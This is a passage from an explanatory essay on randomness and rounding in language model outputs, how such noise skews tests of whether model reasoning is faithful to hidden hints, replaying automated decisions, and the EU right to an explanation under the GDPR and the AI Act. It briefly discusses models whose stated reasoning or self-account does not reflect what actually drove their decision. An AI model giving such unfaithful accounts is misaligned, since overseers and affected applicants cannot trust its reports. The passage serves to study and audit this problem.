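Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but rounding can still change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference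 can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the text may then be different. Similar noise affected two of the weather models that Selz and Craig tested.

This variation can distort hint tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer A or B, and a hint towards B doesn't change that. In a quarter of trials, it will answer A without the hint and B with it. The test will then class the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that made no difference. Young always took the most probable token, which should make this rare, but he ran each question only once with each hint. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. If they had run each version only once, they would have had a 16% chance of not seeing the error disappear when they renamed the inputs.

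Replaying a decision exactly requires the same model weights and software, the complete input (including any instructions the user never saw), the same random numbers, and the same order of arithmetic. A company that runs its own model can record all of this, but a customer of an online service usually cannot, and the provider may have updated the model since the decision.

A successful replay shows that the records are complete and that nobody has altered the result, but not why the model decided as it did. Replaying the morning of the forecaster who watches a neighbour's umbrella would produce the same forecast without showing that the umbrella mattered. The inspector can test whether it did by replaying the morning with only the umbrella removed and seeing whether the forecast changes.

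### The right to an explanation in EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the company had to do.

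In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

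A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin, where the formula behind his COMPAS score stayed secret. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision.

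A lender that uses a short points formula can meet the Court's standard by showing how it added up the points. If a language model makes the decision, its own account may not describe how it made the decision, and a list of its weights would be no easier to understand than any other algorithm. The lender could instead rerun the application with different data, enough times to allow for random variation, and report which changes altered the result. It would have to test combinations of facts as well as single facts. Otherwise, it might tell the applicant with high debts and a missed payment that neither had made a difference.
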